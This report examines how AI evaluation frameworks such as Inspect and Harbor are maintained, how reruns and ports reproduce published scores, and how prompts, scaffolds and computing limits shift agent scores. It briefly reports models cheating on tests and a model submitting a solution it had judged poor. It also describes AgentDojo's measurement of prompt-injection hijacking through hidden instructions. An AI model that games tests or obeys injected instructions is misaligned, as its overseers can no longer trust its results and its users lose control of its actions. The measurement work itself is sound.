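Harbor, like Inspect, is a framework for running agentic tests. It is the framework for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents' work on the command line, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Meridian Labs makes a package, Inspect Harbor, that runs Harbor's tests from Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's list of evaluations now includes many of these tests, such as the coding test Aider Polyglot. The package spares people from reimplementing each test, but a score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 may now come from either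 framework.

Evaluators can translate results from the many frameworks in use into a common format instead of choosing a single framework. Batzner and colleagues have written converters for popular harnesses and leaderboards, and their database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. A common format makes it easier to find two conflicting scores for the same model, but it can't recover a setting missing from both sources.

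### Who maintains the shared tools

Inspect began as a government project, but the institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. Meridian also makes many of the add-ons, including the package that runs Claude Code and Codex CLI inside Inspect. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian so that the tool would remain independent of any AI lab. IT Brief New Zealand linked the move to a wider debate about who should control the tools that assess AI models. A company is more likely to accept a bad result from a neutral organisation's tool than from a competitor's.

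This arrangement also concentrates the work among a few people. One account on PyPI, the site from which `pip` installs Python packages, lists 12 projects, including Inspect, Inspect Evals and several of Meridian's add-ons. Other people may have access to the same projects, but an attacker who took over that account could reach many evaluators at once. Some of the work has come from people without secure jobs. An independent programmer whose code became the basis for Inspect Harbor asked on the funding site Manifund for another $10,000 to cover the next month while looking for long-term support.

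Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, has had a less stable history than the framework. It was a joint project of the UK institute, the Vector Institute (a Canadian AI research centre) and Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that managed the collection under contract from January 2025. Volunteers wrote many of the tests. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who ran the project, organised volunteers into five-week groups to keep up with new publications, as they describe in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025).

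By September 2025 the project was short of money. Arcadia Impact had asked the institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but received funding for only 1.2 because of budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax. Arcadia then asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 to cover the next three months, and warned that without the money most bug fixes might stop.

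Staff at government institutes were already unhappy with parts of the collection. Arcadia collected detailed comments from six people at the UK institute and two at CAISI. Some users didn't trust the implementations and rechecked them, duplicating work that a shared collection is supposed to save. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for instance because a tool was misconfigured or a model had cheated. An update to one of Hugging Face's software packages stopped some tests from working. Arcadia also warned that such an update could change how a test behaves without anyone noticing, which is worse for reproducibility because users at least know not to trust the score when a test crashes.

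Arcadia got its $50,000, partly from individuals who distribute donors' money through the site. One of them, Apollo's head Marius Hobbhahn, contributed $10,000 but argued that a large funder should provide "hundreds of thousands or millions". He seems right, given that a few months of support for the shared test code depended on small grants, while Arcadia's users included government institutes testing models before release.

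### From a collection to a register

Inspect Evals started as a handful of examples and grew to more than 120 implementations in one package. A change to a shared dependency could break an unrelated test, and the maintainers couldn't thoroughly check every submission without long delays. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* announced that the project would stop accepting code for new tests from 8 May 2026. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. The older tests remain in the package.

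The register makes some reruns easier. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, each entry points to one exact commit, and the user downloads that commit and installs its dependencies separately. Two tests can therefore require incompatible versions of the same software without conflict. Authors must also pin external assets such as datasets, which many older research projects failed to do.

In exchange, users must check more themselves. To enter the register, a test must use Inspect, follow its basic format, include a standard file describing the package and pin its assets. Most quality checks inform users but don't block a submission. A listing is therefore evidence that a test is packaged properly, but only weak evidence that it scores answers correctly. An outsider checking a developer's score should read some transcripts before trusting it.

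The code can also disappear, because the register links to other people's repositories and an author could delete one. Saving a copy early guards against this, as it does for datasets that go offline.

By November 2026, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, had taken over maintaining Inspect Evals. The page for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) still lists the UK institute as the author, so a user who reads only that line could think a government body maintains the project. The project now accepts code changes only from contributors approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them.

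Users also have to keep their versions of Inspect and Inspect Evals compatible. Inspect Evals went from version 0.22.0 on 25 September 2026 to version 0.30.0 on 23 November. Version 0.30.0 requires Inspect 0.3.285 or newer, so someone reproducing a score produced with Inspect 0.3.263 needs an older release of Inspect Evals.

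## What has happened when people reran tests with shared tools?

Reruns have usually come close to the original score when evaluators had the original code and settings, or when the test was a simple set of multiple-choice questions. When scores differed, evaluators often couldn't find out why because nobody had published the settings behind the first result. Checking an old result without rerunning the model has been even harder. For most of the ready-made tests in Inspect Evals, there isn't enough public evidence to reconstruct an earlier claim about how models performed.

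### Moving the same tasks to a new platform

METR's switch from Vivaria to Inspect gives the most direct evidence of how changing frameworks affects results, because METR ran the same models on the same tasks in both.

METR measures a model by its time horizon. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, has the model attempt tasks of very different lengths, and works out the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour has a roughly even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person one hour.

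In January 2026, METR changed its tasks at the same time as its platform. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. A reader who saw only that GPT-5's time horizon had risen from 138 to 214 minutes couldn't tell which change was responsible. METR therefore ran some models in several combinations of platform and tasks, with these results in minutes:

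| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | Revised tasks, Vivaria | Revised tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 35% lower in Inspect than in Vivaria and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% higher, while those of the other three models changed by 17% or less. These estimates are very imprecise. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in Vivaria ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes. Every Inspect estimate fell within the matching Vivaria interval, but METR warns against reading much into that. Its intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which were the same in both frameworks, so they are too wide for this comparison.

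METR also used paired t-tests, which suit the question better because they remove much of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. For each task, it took the difference between the model's scores on the two platforms, then tested whether the average difference was too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, even Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose time horizon had moved by 42 minutes. This is probably because a strong model's time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and a few extra successes on those could move the time horizon a lot without changing the average score much.

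METR suspects that the scaffolds, including their prompts, explain the gap for GPT-4o and o3. It writes that "for some reason" Vivaria's scaffold got slightly better performance from both models. So METR was comparing two harnesses, and its figures don't show what would happen if someone moved a scaffold to Inspect unchanged.

METR also compared scores task by task. Vivaria gave the higher average score on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, an imbalance METR attributes mostly to GPT-4o and o3. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference, but with just five models per task, this test could only have detected large differences.

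The two platforms nearly agreed on the revised tasks. The 16-minute gap for o3 shrank to three minutes and changed direction. METR doesn't explain why, and the change is a little puzzling because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. One possible reason is that METR had removed or repaired tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and two scaffolds might well differ most on such tasks.

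METR attributes most of the changes in its published estimates to the revised tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the platform. That seems right for the three models it ran in all four combinations. For o3, changing the tasks within Vivaria added 22 minutes to the estimate, and then changing the platform added three. METR published no such comparison for GPT-5, so the explanation of that model's 55% rise relies on results from other models. The choice of tasks also affected METR's best-known finding, how fast time horizons grow. Since 2023 they had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones.

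METR didn't re-estimate 19 models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to how the scaffold handles tools. It skipped others because they were far behind the best models when they came out, so new estimates would hardly have affected the trend. The new estimates for GPT-4-32k and o1-preview still come from Vivaria, because METR ran both models on the revised tasks before they were retired and couldn't rerun them in Inspect afterwards.

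METR had advantages that most people rerunning a test lack. It had written Vivaria, it ran both sets of tests itself, and it knew every setting. An outsider with only METR's published description would probably have seen larger gaps and had more trouble explaining them.

### Comparing answers one at a time

Two runs can have similar averages even though the model got different questions right. Batzner and colleagues checked for this in HELM, Stanford's shared framework, by rerunning three models on fourteen of its tests and comparing the score on each question with the one in HELM's official records.

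The researchers couldn't compare anything on one test, which involves judging whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM selects the examples for this test from a larger dataset. The researchers used the same HELM recipe as the official run but got different examples, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. Someone who looked only at the two overall scores would have thought they came from the same questions.

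On another test, HELM's records for Pythia, a family of open-weight models, contained empty replies, all scored zero. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves, it produced real answers and earned low scores above zero. The official zeros therefore came from a fault in how the model was served and did not measure its ability. This is a good argument for publishing outputs along with scores, since anyone who opens the file can see that a reply is empty.

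Agreement was about 92% on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, which is roughly what the researchers would expect from random variation in the models' answers. They couldn't explain some smaller disagreements.

### Matching a new version to a published score

Many tests in Inspect Evals are ports, meaning they were first written for other software and a contributor then reimplemented them for Inspect. The maintainers had to decide how close a port's score should be to the original test's score.

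Abbas and colleagues described a procedure in 2025 in which contributors ran frontier models on part of the test and checked that the scores were within 5% of those from the original implementation. Contributors had to investigate larger deviations, which were "fairly common" because authors often hadn't published details such as the temperature or the exact endpoint (the address through which a provider serves a particular model). A contributor can try several plausible settings, but the one that reproduces the original score may not be the one the authors used.

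Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset when they could, but they often used a random subset, with a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the data. Simple tests are cheap enough to run in full. Batzner and colleagues estimate that a test of 1,000 short questions costs about a dollar with a mid-priced model, including a second model to grade the answers. But they assumed answers of only 20 tokens, and a reasoning model or an agent can easily produce thousands of times as many.

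Small subsets make the 5% rule hard to apply. A 10% sample of a 200-question test has only 20 questions, each worth five percentage points, so one changed answer can use up the entire tolerance. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that subsets add noise and may miss rare but important cases.

Agentic tests were harder to check because they have few tasks, and the agent might fail all of them. A port with a broken tool would then give the same score as a working port of a very hard test. Contributors therefore had to read the logs to make sure that the agent wasn't failing because of an obvious fault they could fix.

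The results of these checks are public for some ports. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* calls for a small table of the contributor's scores beside the paper's, and a list of any deviations from the original method. For example, the page for its port of *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, has such a table.

How closely that port matches the original can depend on how the scores are averaged. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, recalculated the overall scores for GPT-4o from the published tables. With every question weighted equally, the port scored 21.5% and the original 22.3%. But the original paper recommends a harmonic mean across the tasks, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. By that measure, the port scored higher than the original, at 7.9% to 6.0%.

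The 5% rule could mean five percentage points or 5% of the original score. Under the first reading, the port passes with both averages. Under the second, it passes when every question counts equally but fails with the harmonic mean, where its score is 31% higher than the original.

Qin and Tong also recalculated the results for a port of a personality test. For three older models, the port's scores differed from the original paper's by an average of 4.0 to 5.5 points per trait, but each model's traits ranked in the same order. A researcher using either version would therefore have reached the same conclusion about which traits a model shows most strongly, but perhaps not about the exact level of a trait.

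Two programs can measure the same thing and still report different numbers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. In an example from Batzner and colleagues, one common script gives Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 5.47 and another gives 8.79. The model's total prediction error is the same in both, but the first script divides it by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words, which is smaller. A researcher who compared 5.47 from one paper with 8.79 from another could conclude that a harmless change had damaged the model.

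The port checks also go out of date. Every time someone updated a test, Abbas and colleagues had to repeat the manual testing, which took a lot of work. For a fix to an existing test, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* now suggests a trial run on a few items (ten, for example) and a comparison with any available reference results. Inspect Evals doesn't require this comparison for the new tests in its register.

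### Developers' scores against independent ones

The studies so far mostly compare one evaluator's code with another's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has checked scores that developers reported for their own models. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer choices each.

Epoch AI runs its evaluations in Inspect. For GPQA Diamond, it uses a lightly modified version of the Inspect Evals code and usually runs each model 16 times. It leaves the temperature at the provider's default, gives the model no worked examples and asks it to reason before answering.

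For the comparison, Epoch AI chose the best-performing model from each of eight developers, among those it had tested itself. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
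| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, a measure of that score's uncertainty. For Llama 4 Maverick, the difference of 2.8 points equals one standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32% of the time. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overestimate their models systematically, and it found no sign that they had inflated their scores by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer.

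That is a broad conclusion to draw from eight models and one test. Mistral hadn't published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. For the other seven models, the developers' own scores were higher than Epoch's in six cases, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. This could easily be chance, or the developers may have chosen slightly better settings. Epoch's comparison also couldn't have detected an exaggeration as small as two points, because a reported score had to differ from Epoch's by about four to six points, depending on the model, to count as significant.

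Even so, the comparison suggests that reported scores on this kind of test are not greatly exaggerated. GPQA Diamond results are easy to reproduce, however, because the questions are fixed and each has a single correct letter. The same result on an agentic test would be more impressive, because the two sides would probably use different scaffolds.

Epoch has also published a score that didn't match the developer's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch got 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of three points. That gap would easily have counted as significant in the eight-model comparison, but the comparison included only one model per developer, and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.1. Epoch believes the settings differed but couldn't establish which ones, because organisations that publish scores often don't report their prompt or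 temperature.

Evaluators sometimes adjust their setup until they match a known score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that people who test open-weight models through outside providers have to experiment a lot to do this, because some providers cut replies short or return errors. Correcting for these faults is sensible, since they aren't the model's, but a match reached this way is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt. Evaluators look for mistakes while the scores disagree and tend to stop once they agree, so a mistake that pushes the score towards the published number is likely to go unnoticed. The same concern applies to Inspect Evals' investigations of deviations and to CAISI's tuning of its ExploitBench scaffold to match the official version.

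### Running a test now and checking an old claim

Suppose a 2024 paper reported that model A beat model B on some test. A rerun today can show which model is better now, but not whether the original answers were scored correctly. Checking the scoring requires those answers, or at least a sufficiently detailed table of results.

Qin and Tong, of Wuhan University, examined how often this evidence is public. They started with 129 tests from a fixed version of Inspect Evals, then excluded four that relied on files that could change without notice and one they had already audited. For the remaining 124, they tried what they call claim replay, which means reconstructing a historical claim from public evidence.

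They define a successful replay with a formula:

I_q(D, F) = { q(V(f; D)) : f ∈ F }

Here D is the stored evidence, which the calculation requires, and F is a set of reasonable scoring rules. Each rule f turns D into scores V, and q is the question that the claim answers, such as "which model won?" The formula collects the answers to q under every rule in F. If all the rules give the same answer, the evidence settles the claim. Otherwise, the claim depends on which rule the reader prefers.

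Qin and Tong could carry out this calculation for 14 of the 124 tests and had to stop at the other 110. They handled ten tests as a separate random sample, which accounts for seven of the stops. The main review accounts for the other 103:

- In 47 cases, they couldn't establish which versions of the code, data and results belonged together.
- In 35 cases, there were no stored outputs that allowed a comparison of different models on the same items.
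- In 9 cases, a model had graded the answers, but the public material lacked some of the answers, the grader's decisions or the details of the grader.
- The remaining 12 had other problems, such as scores that measured different things or no rule for dealing with missing results.

The random sample shows more clearly what was missing. For MMIU, a test of understanding several images at once, 25.5 gigabytes of data are public, but the much smaller files recording different models' answers are not. In a capture-the-flag test, one model had stopped after 42 of 78 challenges. Counting the other 36 as failures would mean inventing results, and leaving them out would mean comparing models on different challenges. Agent Bench's scoring code inspects the computer after the agent has finished, so a complete transcript wouldn't be enough without a record of the computer's final state.

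FrontierScience, which CAISI ran in Inspect without trouble, was also among the tests at which they stopped. Its questions and grading instructions are public, but the only public results were from a demonstration with one model on 15 questions of each type. Those results didn't include the grader's decisions for a group of models, so there was nothing to check a comparison against.

The census sets a very strict standard. Qin and Tong searched each test's code and documentation, along with the papers, datasets and official pages that these linked to. A test counted as a stop if one necessary piece of evidence was missing from these sources, even if a researcher had the right log on a private server. Many contributors were trying to let people run a test in Inspect and had no reason to preserve evidence for a comparison between models. The 110 stops are therefore not failed reruns, and they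 reflect what people publish more than whether their results were right.

The standard was lenient about evidence, however. The port of BIG-Bench Extra Hard counted as one of the 14 successes, although the only evidence was published score tables, without the model's answers. Qin and Tong could check the averages, but not whether the scoring code had marked each answer correctly.

Even complete evidence may leave a claim open to dispute. AgentDojo, the test that they had audited before, measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Qin and Tong kept the recorded attacks fixed and changed only the way of counting them. A lower percentage is better:

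| Way of counting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published method | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Only runs in which the agent completed the user's task | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

Qin and Tong open their paper with an example in which Claude ranks first under two methods, but Gemini and GPT-4o mini swap places. They describe both methods as documented there, but their appendix lists the second as their own proposal and classifies it as disputed. Their main analysis therefore leaves it out and has a single ranking. The example shows that asking a different and fairly natural question would have produced another ranking, not that AgentDojo's published ranking is wrong.

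Their results for TheAgentCompany, a test of office work, are more convincing evidence because the test's documentation supports both ways of scoring. On 34 tasks, a run with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Inspect averaged 36% when partly finished tasks received partial credit, while a run of the original version with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 22%. When only fully completed tasks counted, Sonnet scored higher, with five tasks (15%) to Haiku's four (12%). The two runs also used different models, so they couldn't show whether the Inspect port matched the original.

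Publishing Inspect's logs would fill many of the gaps that Qin and Tong found. Epoch AI publishes them for most of the tests it runs, so an outsider can read a model's answers to GPQA Diamond and see how Inspect scored them. But it withheld the logs for a set of competition mathematics problems because of a copyright question, and for FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, it shows only the ten public questions. Epoch AI also said that its published code was the same as or "extremely close" to the code it had run, and that it planned to record the exact version in future.

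## How much do prompts, scaffolds and computing resources change a score?

Rewording the prompt of a multiple-choice test usually changes a recent model's score by a few points at most, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Replacing one good scaffold with another often makes as little difference, but a scaffold that suits a model badly can lower its score by 30 points or more. An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. In one experiment, higher memory and processor limits raised a model's score by six points.

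### Question-and-answer tests

The two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, caused a public argument in 2023. Hugging Face, whose leaderboard showed the lower score, found that much of the gap came from how each harness determined the model's answer.

A harness can use the model's probabilities for the next fragment of text in several ways. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives 40% to "The", 30% to "B" and 20% to "A". MMLU's original code compared only the four answer letters, so it would pick B and mark the model right. HELM took the most likely fragment overall, here "The", and would mark the model wrong. EleutherAI's harness, which produced the 48.8, compared the probabilities of the four answers written out in full. The right answer could score below a wrong one just because it was longer, since every extra word lowers the total probability.

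Tests of current models mostly avoid this problem, because the model writes a reply and the harness searches it for a letter. But the instructions still vary. Epoch AI compared the defaults that four public libraries use for GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions:

| Library | Answer format it asks for | Asks for step-by-step reasoning? | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
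| EleutherAI's harness | None | Yes | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | Yes | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | The letter | No | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | No | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the question. In simple-evals, two of Anthropic's Claude models get a long system message and reasoning models get none, so defaults can differ between models even within a single library. OpenAI publishes two of the four libraries, and they differ on nearly everything in the table.

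Changing the prompt and temperature had little measurable effect when Epoch tested gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of only about 12 questions, and Epoch saw similar swings when it repeated a run with the same code. That noise could easily hide a real effect of two or three points. Epoch adds that prompts mattered more for older models. This makes sense, because a reasoning model works through the question whether or not the prompt tells it to, while an older model might answer at once unless told to think first.

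Mistakes in extracting the answer can also lower a score. Harnesses typically search the reply for a fixed pattern of text. A pattern written to match "Answer: B" will miss "the correct option is (B)", so the model gets no credit for a right answer. METR similarly found that its scoring code for an agentic test rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. Rescoring the stored outputs fixed the problem. Anyone who gets a surprisingly low score should probably read some of the rejected answers before changing the prompt.

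The message format a harness uses to communicate with a model can also affect the score. Most providers accept a common format based on OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, which makes it convenient for testing many models. But Epoch notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, from its newer Responses interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common format on tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a user played by a second model. The likely reason is that the common format can drop the model's reasoning from earlier steps, which matters much more in a long conversation than for a single question.

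### Scaffolds for agents

A scaffold gives the agent tools and a memory, and it determines what happens when a step fails. Many researchers call a product such as Claude Code a harness, although it supplies only the scaffold.

On SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch considers the scaffold the most important choice when setting up an agentic test, especially for weaker models.

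More recent research on the same test found much smaller effects. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study that compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. On 447 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within two points of each other with both models tested, and the researchers could rule out a true difference of more than five points. When five models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed about 13% of the results, and running the same scaffold again also reversed about 13%.

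OpenCode scored lower than Claude Code, by up to nine points on the 447 tasks. With one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, roughly half of the gap involved runs in which the model reached its 32,000-token output limit mid-step, often before writing any repair. The model hit the same limit in Claude Code, but Claude Code automatically prompted it to continue. So a simple rule for handling interruptions may have been worth several points.

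It isn't clear why Epoch's gaps were so much larger, but Epoch looked at older models, which may have needed more help from the scaffold. Some large gaps in the literature come from scaffolds that were badly connected to the test. Dickson mentions a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the test) and 73.4% with the full adapter. Chance explains some of the smaller gaps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that scores from single runs of the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This variation is too small to explain Epoch's 11% and 15% gaps, but large enough to explain many of the improvements that companies advertise.

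In February 2026, METR tested whether Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex would outperform its own scaffolds. Critics had doubted METR's time horizons because they expected the companies' heavily optimized scaffolds to do better. METR's own scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, in which an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and further copies rate them. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, both inside Inspect, and compared the results with its earlier measurements.

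METR compared the scaffolds using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results at random to see how often each scaffold does better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, METR's scaffold, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on the agent's work, while METR's tasks require the agent to work alone. GPT-5 often finished a run in Codex by offering to do more, although no user was present to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

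METR also checked whether it had given the products too few tokens. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. The test covered only two models, and METR thinks its versions of the products could do moderately better with small changes, such as a prompt that discourages the agent from giving up early. Still, the test is good evidence that METR had not badly underestimated these models by using plain scaffolds.

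An average score can hide a scaffold's large effects on particular kinds of task. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 80 programming tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and in a neutral one, and the overall scores differed by only 1.25 points. But the Anthropic scaffold scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks that involved existing code repositories and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result. If it holds up, a test's mix of tasks could determine which scaffold appears better.

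The choice of scaffold affects token use more consistently than it affects scores. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source scaffolds, using two models, and found score gaps of zero to eight points but differences of up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task. In the Shandong study, Claude Code's first message to the model contained 16,581 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, against 829 for mini-SWE-agent. Agents resend this text at every step, which over 50 steps comes to about 829,000 tokens for Claude Code and 41,000 for mini-SWE-agent. If a test limits each task to a million tokens and counts all of them, the agent in Claude Code will have little room left for the work itself, while the one in mini-SWE-agent will have most of the limit available.

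### When the scaffold matters a lot

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, made the widest comparison. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general office and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. These are the average scores out of 100 for four of the models:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
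| Codex | 69.8 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 58.3 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 61.8 | 65.2 | 34.3 |

For nine of the ten models, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B the difference was 39.2 points, partly because the model had trouble with the tools in some scaffolds. No scaffold was best for every model. OpenAI's Codex was the second-worst scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer's scaffold isn't always the best for its own models.

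The scaffold also affects which model scores higher. GLM-5.3 beats Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code but loses to it by 1.9 in Hermes. First place changes less, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads the ten models in only six of the seven scaffolds. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a real difference.

The scoring rule changes how much the scaffold seems to matter. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode leads Codex by 1.7 points when partly finished tasks earn credit and by 13.5 points when only perfect work counts. In one task, many agents made the right decisions about expense claims but left a required clause out of their records. An agent that makes such a mistake loses a fraction of the task's credit under the first rule and all of it under the second, so a scaffold that helps agents finish the last details raises scores much more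 under the stricter rule.

The most prominent example of a scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts an agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has a Standard harness for all models and also records scores from "provider adapters", setups designed for one company's models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement put the 99.9% in its opening paragraph, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* opened with the 62.7%.

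The same thing happened with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% with an adapter. It scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Memory may explain part of the gap. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. An agent that has to work out the rules over many moves depends heavily on what it remembers, so a setup that preserves more of its earlier work could help a lot. But on METR's tasks, even the plain scaffolds probably gave the agents everything they needed.

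The 62.7% and 99.9% runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), so the harness may not account for the whole gap. The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The harness can't solve the puzzles without a model, and the comparison doesn't show how a weaker model would have done with the same help.

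### Memory, time and internet access

An agent writes files, installs software and runs programs, so its score can depend on the machine it uses. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of computing infrastructure problems, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

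The mismatch arose because Anthropic and the leaderboard's provider enforced each task's listed memory and processor limits differently. Software that runs isolated environments has two settings, a guaranteed amount of resources and a limit at which it kills the environment. Anthropic had set both to the same value, so if a task listed 2 gigabytes of memory, an agent that briefly needed 2.1 would lose its environment and fail. The leaderboard's provider let agents temporarily exceed the listed amount.

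Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, compares scores on the test at six levels of computing resources, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The score was six points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest limit. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Raising the resource limit to three times the listed amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but had no clear effect on the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased the score by almost four points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra resources let agents solve tasks in ways they couldn't before.

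One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data science packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they write any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's built-in tools and need much less memory. The limit therefore changes what the task tests. A strict limit favours models that can work with little memory, while a loose one favours models that make good use of heavy software, and both are reasonable to measure.

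Anthropic advises test authors to specify the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the kill limit separately, and to set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the guarantee worked. Anthropic also suggests that readers distrust any lead of less than three points on an agentic leaderboard unless the setups match. The right threshold will vary by test. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, Anthropic found that scores rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory.

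In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight hadn't allowed enough resources for at least one valid solution. Nine had broken or changed because they relied on material from the internet, even though the maintainers had pinned the software images. Claude Code with the same model, Opus 4.6, scored 12.1% higher on the new version, twice the effect Anthropic found from changing resources.

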